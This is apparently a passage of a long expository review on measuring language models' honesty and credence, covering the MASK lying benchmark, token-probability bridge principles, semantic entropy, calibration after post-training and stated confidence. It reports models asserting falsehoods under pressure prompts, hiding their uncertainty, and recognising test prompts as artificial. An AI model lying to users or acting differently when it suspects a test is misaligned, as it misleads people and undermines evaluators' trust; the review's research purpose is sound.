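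Each model estimated both sides of the formula: how likely Robin was to say various things in each of 12 situations, and how likely each situation was given what she had said. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe that it is open. Most models predicted that she would say it was open, following her belief rather than her evidence. Most also ruled out her saying that it was closed but that she didn't believe it. Yet when asked which situations could have led her to say that, the same models often included this one. With reasoning switched on, the models made this kind of mistake in 27% to 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%.

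The written reasoning suggests that the models reached the correct judgements by applying the rule that speakers believe what they assert, without deriving that rule by reasoning about a speaker. When Robin's sentence had no context, the models went straight from a rule about assertion, or the name of Moore's paradox, to the answer that the sentence made no sense in 70% of the reasoning texts. In none did they work from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation that produced an answer, and Zheng and colleagues treat it only as further behaviour, but it fits the mismatch in the ratings.

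None of this shows that a model's own assertions express its credence, because every judgement in the study is about Robin. A model could learn from philosophy texts that Robin's sentence is odd and still flatly assert claims in which its own credence is 0.3. The study also treats belief as all or nothing, so it provides little evidence about how confident Robin should be. To justify the working rule for models, researchers have to compare a model's own assertions with some other measure of its credence. At present, the rule is based on the weaker evidence that models often use what they assert in their other answers, for example when a model that says Paris is the capital of France also gives directions to Paris.

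### Recitation, role-play and changed beliefs

The rule applies only to assertions, and a model can produce the words "Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club*" without asserting anything. It might be translating them from German, quoting a user's essay to correct it, or writing dialogue for a film critic who gets facts wrong. As with Robin's worksheet, we can tell only from the surrounding text whether the model is asserting them.

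A prompt doesn't always make clear whether a model's assertion shows what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The agent knows of a security breach that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze as a novelist would. By the facts in the prompt, the agent lied to the President. But it is doubtful that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because its reply reads like fiction the user had requested.

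A prompt can also change what a model believes, or at least what it consistently says. In another experiment from the same work, researchers told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. This didn't happen when the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen" instead. The researchers think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini's claim to be Qwen was false but sincere, even though Gemini would have contradicted it without that prompt.

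When a model contradicts what it said elsewhere, it may be lying, playing a part or reporting a changed belief. Anyone who wants to measure lying has to distinguish these cases. Whether a role-played character could have credences of its own is a separate question.

### How MASK tests for lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt in *The MASK Benchmark*. They wanted to separate honesty from accuracy, since a model that knows more will make fewer false statements whether or not it is honest. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes to get someone to accept it as true. They define a belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They chose situations, such as writing a press statement, in which a false answer would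 plausibly mislead somebody, instead of testing separately for the intent to deceive.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page that describes the procedure and ranks models, illustrates it with the proposition that visitors can see living woolly mammoths at San Diego Zoo. For a yes-or-no proposition like this one, the test runs as follows:

1. A neutral prompt asks the model three times, in separate conversations, whether the zoo has living mammoths.
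2. If the three answers agree, two further prompts ask related questions whose answers should fit with the first. If any of the answers conflict, the benchmark classes the model as having no belief on the matter.
3. In a new conversation, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. It might, for instance, ask for an advertisement that promises visitors a mammoth.
4. A second language model reads all the replies and records which answer, if any, each one commits to. A phrase such as "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
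5. A program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answer. If they match, the model counts as honest, and if they conflict, it counts as having lied. The program records evasive replies and cases of no belief separately.

Human labels for a sample of 150 examples agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. The table gives results for four of the models that Ren and colleagues tested in 2025, all now old. The last two columns can be calculated from the figures for matching and conflicting answers.

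| Model | Answer matches belief | Answer conflicts with belief | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gets the best honesty score of the four, but only because it so rarely has a consistent answer to contradict. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The drop in honesty scores was smaller, but didn't disappear, when the researchers left out cases where a model had no belief, so part of it comes from larger models having more consistent answers to contradict.

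Some models have since scored much higher. On the Scale Labs ranking, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the best honesty score is about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% when it reasons before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports 95.4% for Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview. But the improvement isn't universal. Of the seven newer models tested in *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, two were far more honest than the old trend would predict, while several others fell on or below the trend line.

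Changes in scoring make some of the other progress hard to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the share of lies on a modified version of MASK fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but it uses MASK-Rectified, a version that doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. Without scores for the same model under both sets of rules, we can't tell how much of the drop from 27% comes from greater honesty and how much comes from the new definition.

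### Is the neutral answer the belief?

MASK's verdicts depend on the assumption that the neutral answer is the model's belief and that the model still holds it under pressure. This is reasonable for well-known facts. If a model says in five neutral conversations that no zoo has living mammoths, an advertisement is unlikely to have changed that belief. Ren and colleagues also removed prompts that cite new evidence or a well-researched thesis, since these might give a model an honest reason to answer differently.

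The Qwen experiment shows that a prompt doesn't need to cite any evidence to persistently change a model's answers. About a quarter of the benchmark's public examples don't measure a belief. In these, as with the secret service agent, the prompt states the fact that the model then denies, and the benchmark assumes that the model believes whatever the prompt says. But a model that reads the prompt as the opening of a story has no reason to believe it, so it can contradict the prompt without contradicting its own beliefs.

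Some evidence suggests that models do see these prompts as artificial. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* asked four Google models whether they would expect to meet various prompts in ordinary use. Three of the four judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it was an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. The paper acknowledges that the questions themselves may have raised a suspicion the models wouldn't otherwise have had. Still, if a model treats a prompt as a test or a story, its false answer is a poor example of a lie.

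Some prompts also ask for the falsehood outright. Scale Labs puts the share of such requests at 15% to 25% in most categories and at about half for disinformation. A model that writes disinformation on request may do harm, because other people could believe it. But the person who asked for it isn't deceived, and the text may be better evidence of the model's willingness to follow instructions than of any intention of its own.

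To defend their method, Ren and colleagues followed each of GPT-4o's answers to the pressure prompts with a question that removed the pressure and asked whether the answer had been true. GPT-4o's replies agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the neutral answer is stable and that the pressure didn't change it permanently. It is weaker evidence of lying, since an actor, who wasn't lying, would also say after the play that the lines weren't true. The follow-up is also a neutral question, so it would repeat any error that neutral questions share. For example, if developers had trained a model to deny an ability that it plainly shows in other conversations, the model would deny it consistently, and MASK would record the denial as its belief.

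We can often tell whether people believe what they say by watching what they do. Someone who says the ice is safe but walks around the lake probably doesn't believe it. If a model only talks and its statements conflict, the statements themselves don't show which one it believes. Models that also run programs or spend money provide better evidence, because their actions may fit only one of the conflicting statements.

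### A model that is 55% sure

For each proposition, MASK classifies a model as either having a belief or having none. Suppose a model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is 0.55. Its classification then depends on how it turns that credence into answers. If it always gives the answer it considers more likely, it will say yes every time, pass every check and count as believing that Fincher directed the film. A model with a credence of 0.99 would get the same result.

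Suppose instead that the model says yes 55% of the time, and that each of its five answers is an independent draw at those odds. All five will agree with probability $0.55^5 + 0.45^5$, or about 7%. In the other 93% of cases, the benchmark will record no belief. A model that answers in the same way with a credence of 0.99 would pass about 95% of the time. The checks are therefore good at removing answers that vary at random, but they reduce a continuous range of credences to two categories, belief and no belief. A few sets of random answers also pass by chance. If the pressure prompt had no effect and the first model's next answer were one more draw at the same 55% odds, that answer would still contradict the recorded belief in nearly half of the cases that had passed, and the benchmark would count each contradiction as a lie.

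When a model really does change its answer under pressure, MASK gives the same verdict whether the model's credence in its original answer is 0.99 or 0.55, although the new answer may not be a lie in the second case. Suppose a model says that Tarantino directed the film because the user wants to hear it. If its credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.99, it has asserted something it considers almost certainly false. If that credence is 0.55, its credence in Tarantino could be up to 0.45. The answer is still a misreport, because a flat assertion suggests much more confidence than that, but it is doubtful that the model believed its statement was false, which the definition of a lie requires.

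MASK also misses misreports that don't involve a contradiction. If the model with a credence of 0.55 says flatly that Fincher directed the film, first in the neutral conversation and again under pressure, MASK counts it as honest both times. A faithfulness score could catch this, but it needs an estimate of the model's credence, which MASK doesn't make.

Models sometimes leave their uncertainty out of their assertions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment that includes MASK, found that the model scored higher for honesty when it reasoned before answering, because its written reasoning often revealed what it knew, or that it was unsure, even when its final answer did not.

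## Can a credence be computed from the probabilities of words?

MASK can't distinguish a model that is 55% sure from one that is 99% sure, because it uses only the model's answers. The model's output probabilities contain more information, but the probability of "Yes" may not be the model's credence.

An output probability concerns which token comes next, while a credence concerns whether a proposition is true, so the two can differ even in a model that predicts text extremely well. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow one. "Green" may therefore be a good guess at the next word even though it describes most bananas poorly. We need a rule to derive a credence from an output probability. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle, and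 they reject all three that they examine.

### Three bridge principles

Suppose we ask a model "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and find these output probabilities for its reply. The figures are invented.

| Token | Output probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.55 |
| yes | 0.10 |
| sure | 0.03 |
| No | 0.15 |
| no | 0.05 |
| probably | 0.08 |
| unsure | 0.02 |
| all others | 0.02 |

Let *X* be the proposition that Fincher directed the film, and $s_X$ a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny it. The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes":

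$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.55, but "yes" and "sure" also affirm the proposition, and sometimes writing "yes" in lowercase doesn't make a model less confident.

The additive principle therefore sums over $C_{\text{Yes}}$, the set of all tokens that mean the same as "Yes":

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

The probabilities of the tokens that affirm the proposition now add up to 0.68, and those of the tokens that deny it add up to 0.20, for a total of only 0.88. Part of the remainder belongs to tokens that have nothing to do with the question, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke" in Keeling and Street's examples. If the probability of "Basingstoke" rose and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" both fell, the additive principle would lower the model's credence that Fincher directed the film, which makes no sense.

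The normalised principle counts only affirmations and denials:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

For the example, this is 0.68/0.88, or about 0.77. Keeling and Street object that this calculation discards too much. We can ignore "Basingstoke" because it expresses no attitude towards the proposition, but the calculation also ignores "probably" and "unsure", which do.

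### What to do with "probably"

In this example, how we count hedged answers makes little difference to the credence. If we count "probably" as a yes, the credence is 0.79. If we count it as 0.7 of a yes and "unsure" as half of one, the credence is 0.76.

It matters much more for a cautious model. Suppose the output probabilities are 0.95 for "probably", 0.049 for "Yes" and 0.001 for "No". The normalised principle uses only the 5% of the probability that falls on "Yes" and "No", and gives a credence of 0.98, although the model nearly always answers "probably", which suggests considerable doubt.

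Keeling and Street trace the difficulty to the use of two scales. "Probably" expresses a degree of confidence through its meaning, and it also has an output probability, which is how likely the model is to produce it. They see no obvious way to combine the two. A weighted average would need a value for every word, including "Yes", and a plain "Yes" doesn't mean the speaker is certain. If "Yes" stands for 0.95 and "No" for 0.05, the average in the first example falls from 0.76 to 0.74. We would have to choose these values, and the more we base them on what the words mean, the closer we come to using the model's stated confidence.

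### Asking in other words

Output probabilities also change with the wording of a question. A model may give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", though both ask about the same proposition. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests scores for this, on the grounds that a score that changes with the phrasing when the meaning stays the same can't faithfully represent confidence in what the sentence says.

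*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) elicited from models the probability that a fixed answer was true, using different but equivalent prompts. Changing the prompt moved the probability by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For 4.0% to 9.1% of answers, the probability crossed 0.8, so a program that acted only on answers above that threshold would treat up to one answer in eleven differently because of the phrasing.

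Who appears to have given the answer makes a larger difference. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The output probability of "true" was 0.16 higher on average when the transcript presented the answer as the model's own than when it presented it as the user's. The researchers had assigned the models every option in turn, right or wrong, so the increase can't be justified as the extra trust a person might reasonably put in an answer they had worked out themselves.

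Averaging over many wordings would give a more reliable number, but it would not remove a bias that all the wordings share, such as a general tendency to say "Yes". We would also still need a reason to think that the average is the credence.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more optimistic. They propose a definition of credence for language models, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. A model minimally assents to a proposition *p* if "yes" has a high enough probability after the question "Is it the case that *p*?" To get a degree of belief, they add up the probabilities of all replies that express assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and do the same for dissent:

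$$A_p = \sum_{a} P(a \mid q_p) \qquad D_p = \sum_{d} P(d \mid q_p)$$

$$cr(p) = \frac{A_p}{A_p + D_p}$$

Here $q_p$ is the question about *p*, *a* runs over the assenting replies and *d* over the dissenting ones. To find the probability of a reply with several tokens, we multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Hofweber and colleagues don't force the model to answer "yes" or "no", because that would change either the question or the model, and they want a definition that applies to any model as it stands.

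This differs from the normalised bridge principle only in the longer replies and the fixed form of the question, so it gives 0.77 if we treat the tokens in the table as complete replies to that question. Hofweber and colleagues also suggest a shortcut that counts only "yes" and "no", and say that its accuracy will vary by model. In the example, the shortcut gives 0.79 with capital letters and 0.67 without.

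The formula produces a number for every language model, but that number can be a credence only if the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that purely pretrained models generally don't. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. A pretrained model's internal states serve to predict text. Any picture of the world they include does its job as long as the predictions are good, whether or not the picture is true.

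Post-training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects the model's internal states partly for truth, so truth becomes part of what those states are for. Perception, for instance through a camera, could have the same effect, and so could pretraining on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the possible objection that raters reward what they believe to be true.

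Their reply to the objection about "probably" is to leave out phrases that describe the model's own confidence. Such phrases ought to match the model's credence, and we can check whether they do only if we calculate the credence without them. That is a good reason to leave them out, but it doesn't show that the remaining replies reveal the credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that *p*" as an assertion of *p* plus a comment, and counting only the assertion. "Probably" can't be separated in this way, since someone who says it hasn't flatly asserted anything, and the cautious model still gets a credence of 0.98.

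The fixed question also leaves the problem of rewording unsolved. We can complete "Is it the case that...?" with either "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" or "the director of *Fight Club* was Fincher", and the definition doesn't specify which to use or ensure that both get the same score.

Researchers could test one consequence of the proposal. Hofweber and colleagues say that a belief with a credence closer to 1 should be harder to give up in light of new evidence. If a model gave up propositions that scored 0.95 as readily as those that scored 0.70, given equally strong evidence against them, the score would not be measuring strength of belief.

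They also restrict the definition to what they call revealed belief, and say that it won't work for models that can answer contrary to what they believe. If a model falsely denied having an ability, the formula would return a credence near 0 that it had the ability. This is a serious limitation, because one of the main reasons for measuring credence is to tell lies from errors.

### Asking the same question many times

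Researchers can estimate a model's credence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting its answers, a method called consistency-based estimation. They can use it when a developer doesn't reveal output probabilities, or when a question has too many possible answers to list in advance, such as "Who directed *Fight Club*?" If a model names Fincher 40 times in 100, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its estimated credence in Fincher is 0.40.

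For one-token answers, the share of repeated samples that give a particular answer approaches that answer's output probability as the number of samples grows, so sampling adds random error but no independent evidence. If the probability is 0.77, a hundred samples will usually give a figure within about eight percentage points of it. Repeated sampling does add information when the model reasons before answering, because the shares then average over many different lines of reasoning.

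The shares also depend on settings that the user controls. For each token *k* the network computes a raw score, $x_k$, and the program converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature, *T*:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one reduces them. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 0.90 to 0.10, and at temperature 2 it becomes about 0.63 to 0.37. Changing the temperature doesn't change the network, so presumably it doesn't change any credence the network has.

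Another common setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, only "Yes" would remain in this example, so the model would answer "Yes" every time. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, has the same effect if that number is one.

Keeling and Street consider the reply that temperature 1 with unrestricted sampling is not an arbitrary choice. Temperature 1 is typically used in training, so it gives the probabilities that training adjusted. It is also preferable mathematically, because it is the only temperature at which the total probability for a proposition does not depend on how many ways the model has of expressing it. At temperature 0.5, the 0.75 for "Yes" rises to 0.90, but if the 0.75 were divided equally among three synonyms, their total would stay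 at 0.75.

This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, and the Minimal Assent Connection depends on it too. But it only explains how to read the distribution over tokens without distortion. Keeling and Street point out that we still lack a positive reason to think the shares indicate a credence.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why how often a pretrained model gives an answer, in any wording, should match how often that answer is right. Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict text better if it lowered the probability of every wording of that answer on those questions. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give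 each answer.

Researchers tested this on trivia and mathematics questions with models of many sizes. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. In a further test on school mathematics problems, the models that could most easily learn to predict their own mix of answers also tended to be the best calibrated.

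The theory explains calibration, but even a perfectly calibrated number can differ from the credence. The mechanism requires information about which answer the model will give, which differs from information about which answer is true. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect that models may be miscalibrated on questions about common misconceptions, because such questions differ from the typical training text their theory assumes.

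### Grouping answers by meaning

To count answers to an open question, we have to decide which ones agree. In 2023 Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a measure called semantic entropy for this purpose. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, researchers sample several answers and put two in the same group if each entails the other. Another language model usually makes that judgement. They then calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version that needs only counts:

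$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Here *M* is the number of groups and $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 40 read "David Fincher", 30 read "It was David Fincher", 20 name Tarantino and 10 name Coppola. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.28 (with natural logarithms). Grouping by meaning puts the 70 Fincher answers together and reduces the entropy to 0.80. If all 100 answers had the same meaning, the grouped entropy would be 0.

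Researchers mainly use semantic entropy to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The entropy measures how spread out the answers to a question are, rather than confidence in a proposition, so it is not a credence. It would still be 0.80 if 70 answers named Tarantino and 20 named Fincher. The share of answers in one group is a better candidate for a credence.

Both numbers can vary for reasons other than doubt. A model asked to name a film that Fincher directed might say *Seven*, *Zodiac* or *The Social Network* on different occasions and be almost certain that each is correct. Grouping answers by meaning also requires deciding how to treat differences in detail. "October 1999" entails "1999" but not the reverse, so a rule that requires entailment in both directions puts the two answers in separate groups even though they don't conflict.

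Complete agreement among a model's answers is also ambiguous. When *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* checked errors by drawing three further answers, all three supported the mistake in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for a Sonnet model. Agreement failed to expose these errors, but it may still have reflected the model's credence, since a model could be confident of something false. However, a model that always gives its best guess would also give the same answer every time, even if its credence were only 0.55.

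In an illustration from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), a prompt about a patient gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while an equivalent prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. Grouping the two phrases gives a total of 0.60 for both prompts. Dixon then converts grouped probabilities into the probabilities that the evidence supports, using a formula fitted to simulated cases where the right probabilities are known. For two older OpenAI models, the converted probabilities were close to the right ones on new cases. They were mostly stable under paraphrase, although the order of the evidence still affected them. Before conversion, the entropy of the words had almost no correlation with the actual uncertainty.

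So word probabilities can carry much information about the evidence without being credences. Dixon doesn't claim to recover a model's "true belief", and the method isn't suited to that, because it fits the conversion to the correct figures. If a model's credence were consistently 0.9 where the evidence supported 0.7, a successful conversion would return 0.7 and hide the overconfidence.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

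Post-training gives output probabilities a different purpose, which Wagner and Abend explain with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model has to predict the next toss. If training rewards correct predictions, the best policy is to say "heads" every time, which is right 60% of the time. Saying "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" otherwise would be right only 52% of the time. The ideal output probability of "heads" is therefore 1, although the model's credence in heads should be 0.6.

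Wagner and Abend conclude that treating the difference as overconfidence is a category error. They criticize, among others, an earlier paper by Yona and others for this, because it equated a model's confidence with the probability of generating its answer. The same problem affects any faithfulness score that estimates confidence from how often a model's answers conflict.

In practice, training usually stops short of that extreme because developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability of answer *y* before this training, $r(y)$ its expected reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. In the standard form of this method, the best compromise is

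$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that "Yes" starts with a probability of 0.75 and "No" with 0.25, and that these are also their chances of being right and earning a reward of 1. Training with $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.83, and training with $\beta = 0.25$ raises it to 0.96. This resembles lowering the temperature, except that users generally don't know $\beta$ and can't reverse the change. If raters also reward agreeing with the user, the probability of "Yes" can rise for reasons unrelated to Fincher.

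OpenAI reported the damage to calibration for GPT-4 in 2023, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a continuing pattern, even where accuracy improves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured it in more recent open-weight models, using the output probabilities of the four options in multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table gives the calibration error, where 0 is perfect. The chat format adds markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking.

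| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy improved by nearly five percentage points. The error rose by about 0.05 for the larger Llama model and 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model, so no single correction would work for all the models.

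A model's calibration depends on the kind of post-training it receives. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a pretrained Mistral model and a version trained on example answers were both better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between answers. Their theory predicts this, because training on examples still rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a similar explanation for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward rather than to match those frequencies. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the first token's distribution narrowed during training, with its entropy falling steadily.

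Post-training can change how these probabilities relate to correctness without erasing the information in them. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one Qwen model on the same mathematics problems by different methods. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. Before any reasoning, confidence was higher for a solved problem than for an unsolved one in 59% of comparisons for the starting model, but in only 32% after reinforcement learning. Confidence became useful again once the reasoning was complete. A vote among the most confident tenth of the reinforcement-trained model's solutions gave the right answer 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them.

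This measure isn't a credence in any particular proposition. Before the reasoning starts, it may largely reflect how predictable the model's opening words are. But the results show that the effect of post-training can depend on where in a reply we measure it, and a single correction for temperature would miss that variation.

Reasoning can distort the shares even without post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were underconfident on school mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. That share partly reflects how often a line of reasoning goes wrong.

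This is a problem for the Minimal Assent Connection. Hofweber and colleagues deny that purely pretrained models generally have beliefs, yet those models have the best-calibrated output probabilities. Post-training may give a model beliefs by rewarding truth, but it also changes the probabilities from which they calculate its credences. A current assistant might believe that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, while its 0.96 probability for "Yes" mostly reflects the strength of a training penalty. To determine its credence, researchers would need evidence other than its output probabilities.

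## Is a model's stated confidence its credence?

The simplest alternative to output probabilities is to ask the model. A user can ask how sure it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and get a reply such as "95%". Unlike an output probability, this reply is about a proposition. But it is also a string of tokens, and training influences it like any other output.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, had to train GPT-3 to state its confidence. They used about 10,000 of its own answers to problems such as addition and subtraction, each paired with a confidence level, and then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether a proposed answer was true and used the output probability of "True" as the confidence. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) asked chat models for their best guess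 and the probability that it was correct. Miao Xiong and colleagues compared many such prompts and found that models were often overconfident, though less so as they became more capable. Most current experiments use variants of these methods. Models can now give a usable percentage without special training, but later work has shown how much the percentage depends on the way researchers ask for it.

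### A percentage, a phrase or a hedge

Models use only a small part of a percentage scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence, from 0 to 100, in their answers to about 3,100 questions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave "100" for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave "95", and was right 85% of the time when it did. If a model gives the same number by default for many questions, we can't tell from that number whether its credence is 0.85 or 0.99.

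Dai and Wang found that, for every model, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale. They also tried a scale on which 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant absolute certainty, and the replies still clustered near the top. On that scale, "90" stands for (90 − 60)/40, or 0.75. A model that replies "90" on both this scale and the usual one is probably not following the new instructions, since changing the scale should not make it less confident.

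Researchers can also offer a choice of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives models ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and specifies the range each one covers, so that "Likely" means 0.6 to 0.7. After fine-tuning, a model may not even need meaningful phrases. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to express how likely it was to be right on a five-level scale, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better as labels than words from "lowest" to "highest".

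In ordinary use, a model is more likely to put a hedge in its answer. Researchers call the attempt to match such hedges to the model's accuracy "linguistic calibration". *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) trained GPT-3 to add expressions of uncertainty, such as "I think", when its top token had a low probability. Its answers were right 74% of the time with a hedge and 83% without one. When GPT-3 was trained to add expressions of certainty instead, its answers were right 79% of the time with or without them.

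A model can also express doubt by making a weaker claim. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, imagine a model that wrongly thinks Los Angeles may be the largest city in the United States. It could answer "possibly Los Angeles" or "60% Los Angeles", decline to answer, or answer "a coastal city". Their system produces the last kind of answer by sampling many answers, grouping them by meaning, and writing a claim vague enough to cover the number of groups needed for a chosen level of accuracy. This is useful to a reader, but it changes the proposition, so we can't infer the model's confidence in Los Angeles from its high confidence in "a coastal city".

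### Asking for several estimates

Some prompts ask for several guesses, each with its own probability. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reproduces one that asks for the two best guesses. This makes the model consider an alternative. If it gives Fincher 0.7, it should give Quentin Tarantino at most 0.3. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that asking for two guesses reduced Qwen3-32B's average calibration error across four text classification datasets from 0.235 to 0.202.

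Another approach is to ask the model for several estimates of the same probability, since people can sometimes improve their accuracy by averaging their own estimates. Jhang (2026) tested this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a study with 31,672 planned measurements. Jhang compared a direct prompt for one probability with a prompt for five, each with a weight for how likely the model thought that estimate was, and took the weighted average of the five.

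One question was how likely it was that Tomasz, who hikes every weekend and keeps a list of the birds he sees, drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol replied "2%" when asked directly. In a separate conversation, it gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the direct answer.

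In the first stage, Jhang gave six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, kinds of problems known to bias human judgement. Some, for example, mentioned an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate, and others revealed an outcome before asking how likely it had been. Of 45 tests fixed in advance, 11 confirmed a difference between the two prompts in the predicted direction. Only one difference was large enough to matter by the standard Jhang had set beforehand, and it was harmful. When asked for five estimates, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave lower probabilities to outcomes the prompt had just said had happened.

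In a later stage, Jhang separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights, rather than for five unweighted estimates, increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems that Bayes' rule can solve. On problems that presented the same facts in different ways, it increased the error by 2.05 points and the gap between presentations by 3.88 points. In the replies that included weights, the weighted and unweighted averages differed by less than 0.07 points on every measure. So asking for weights had changed the estimates themselves, and using the weights had almost no effect.

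A difference of three or four points is small for many purposes, but it counts against treating the average of five estimates as closer to the credence than a single estimate. The five are also not independent measurements, because the model writes them all in one reply and each can depend on the ones before it.

### One report among many

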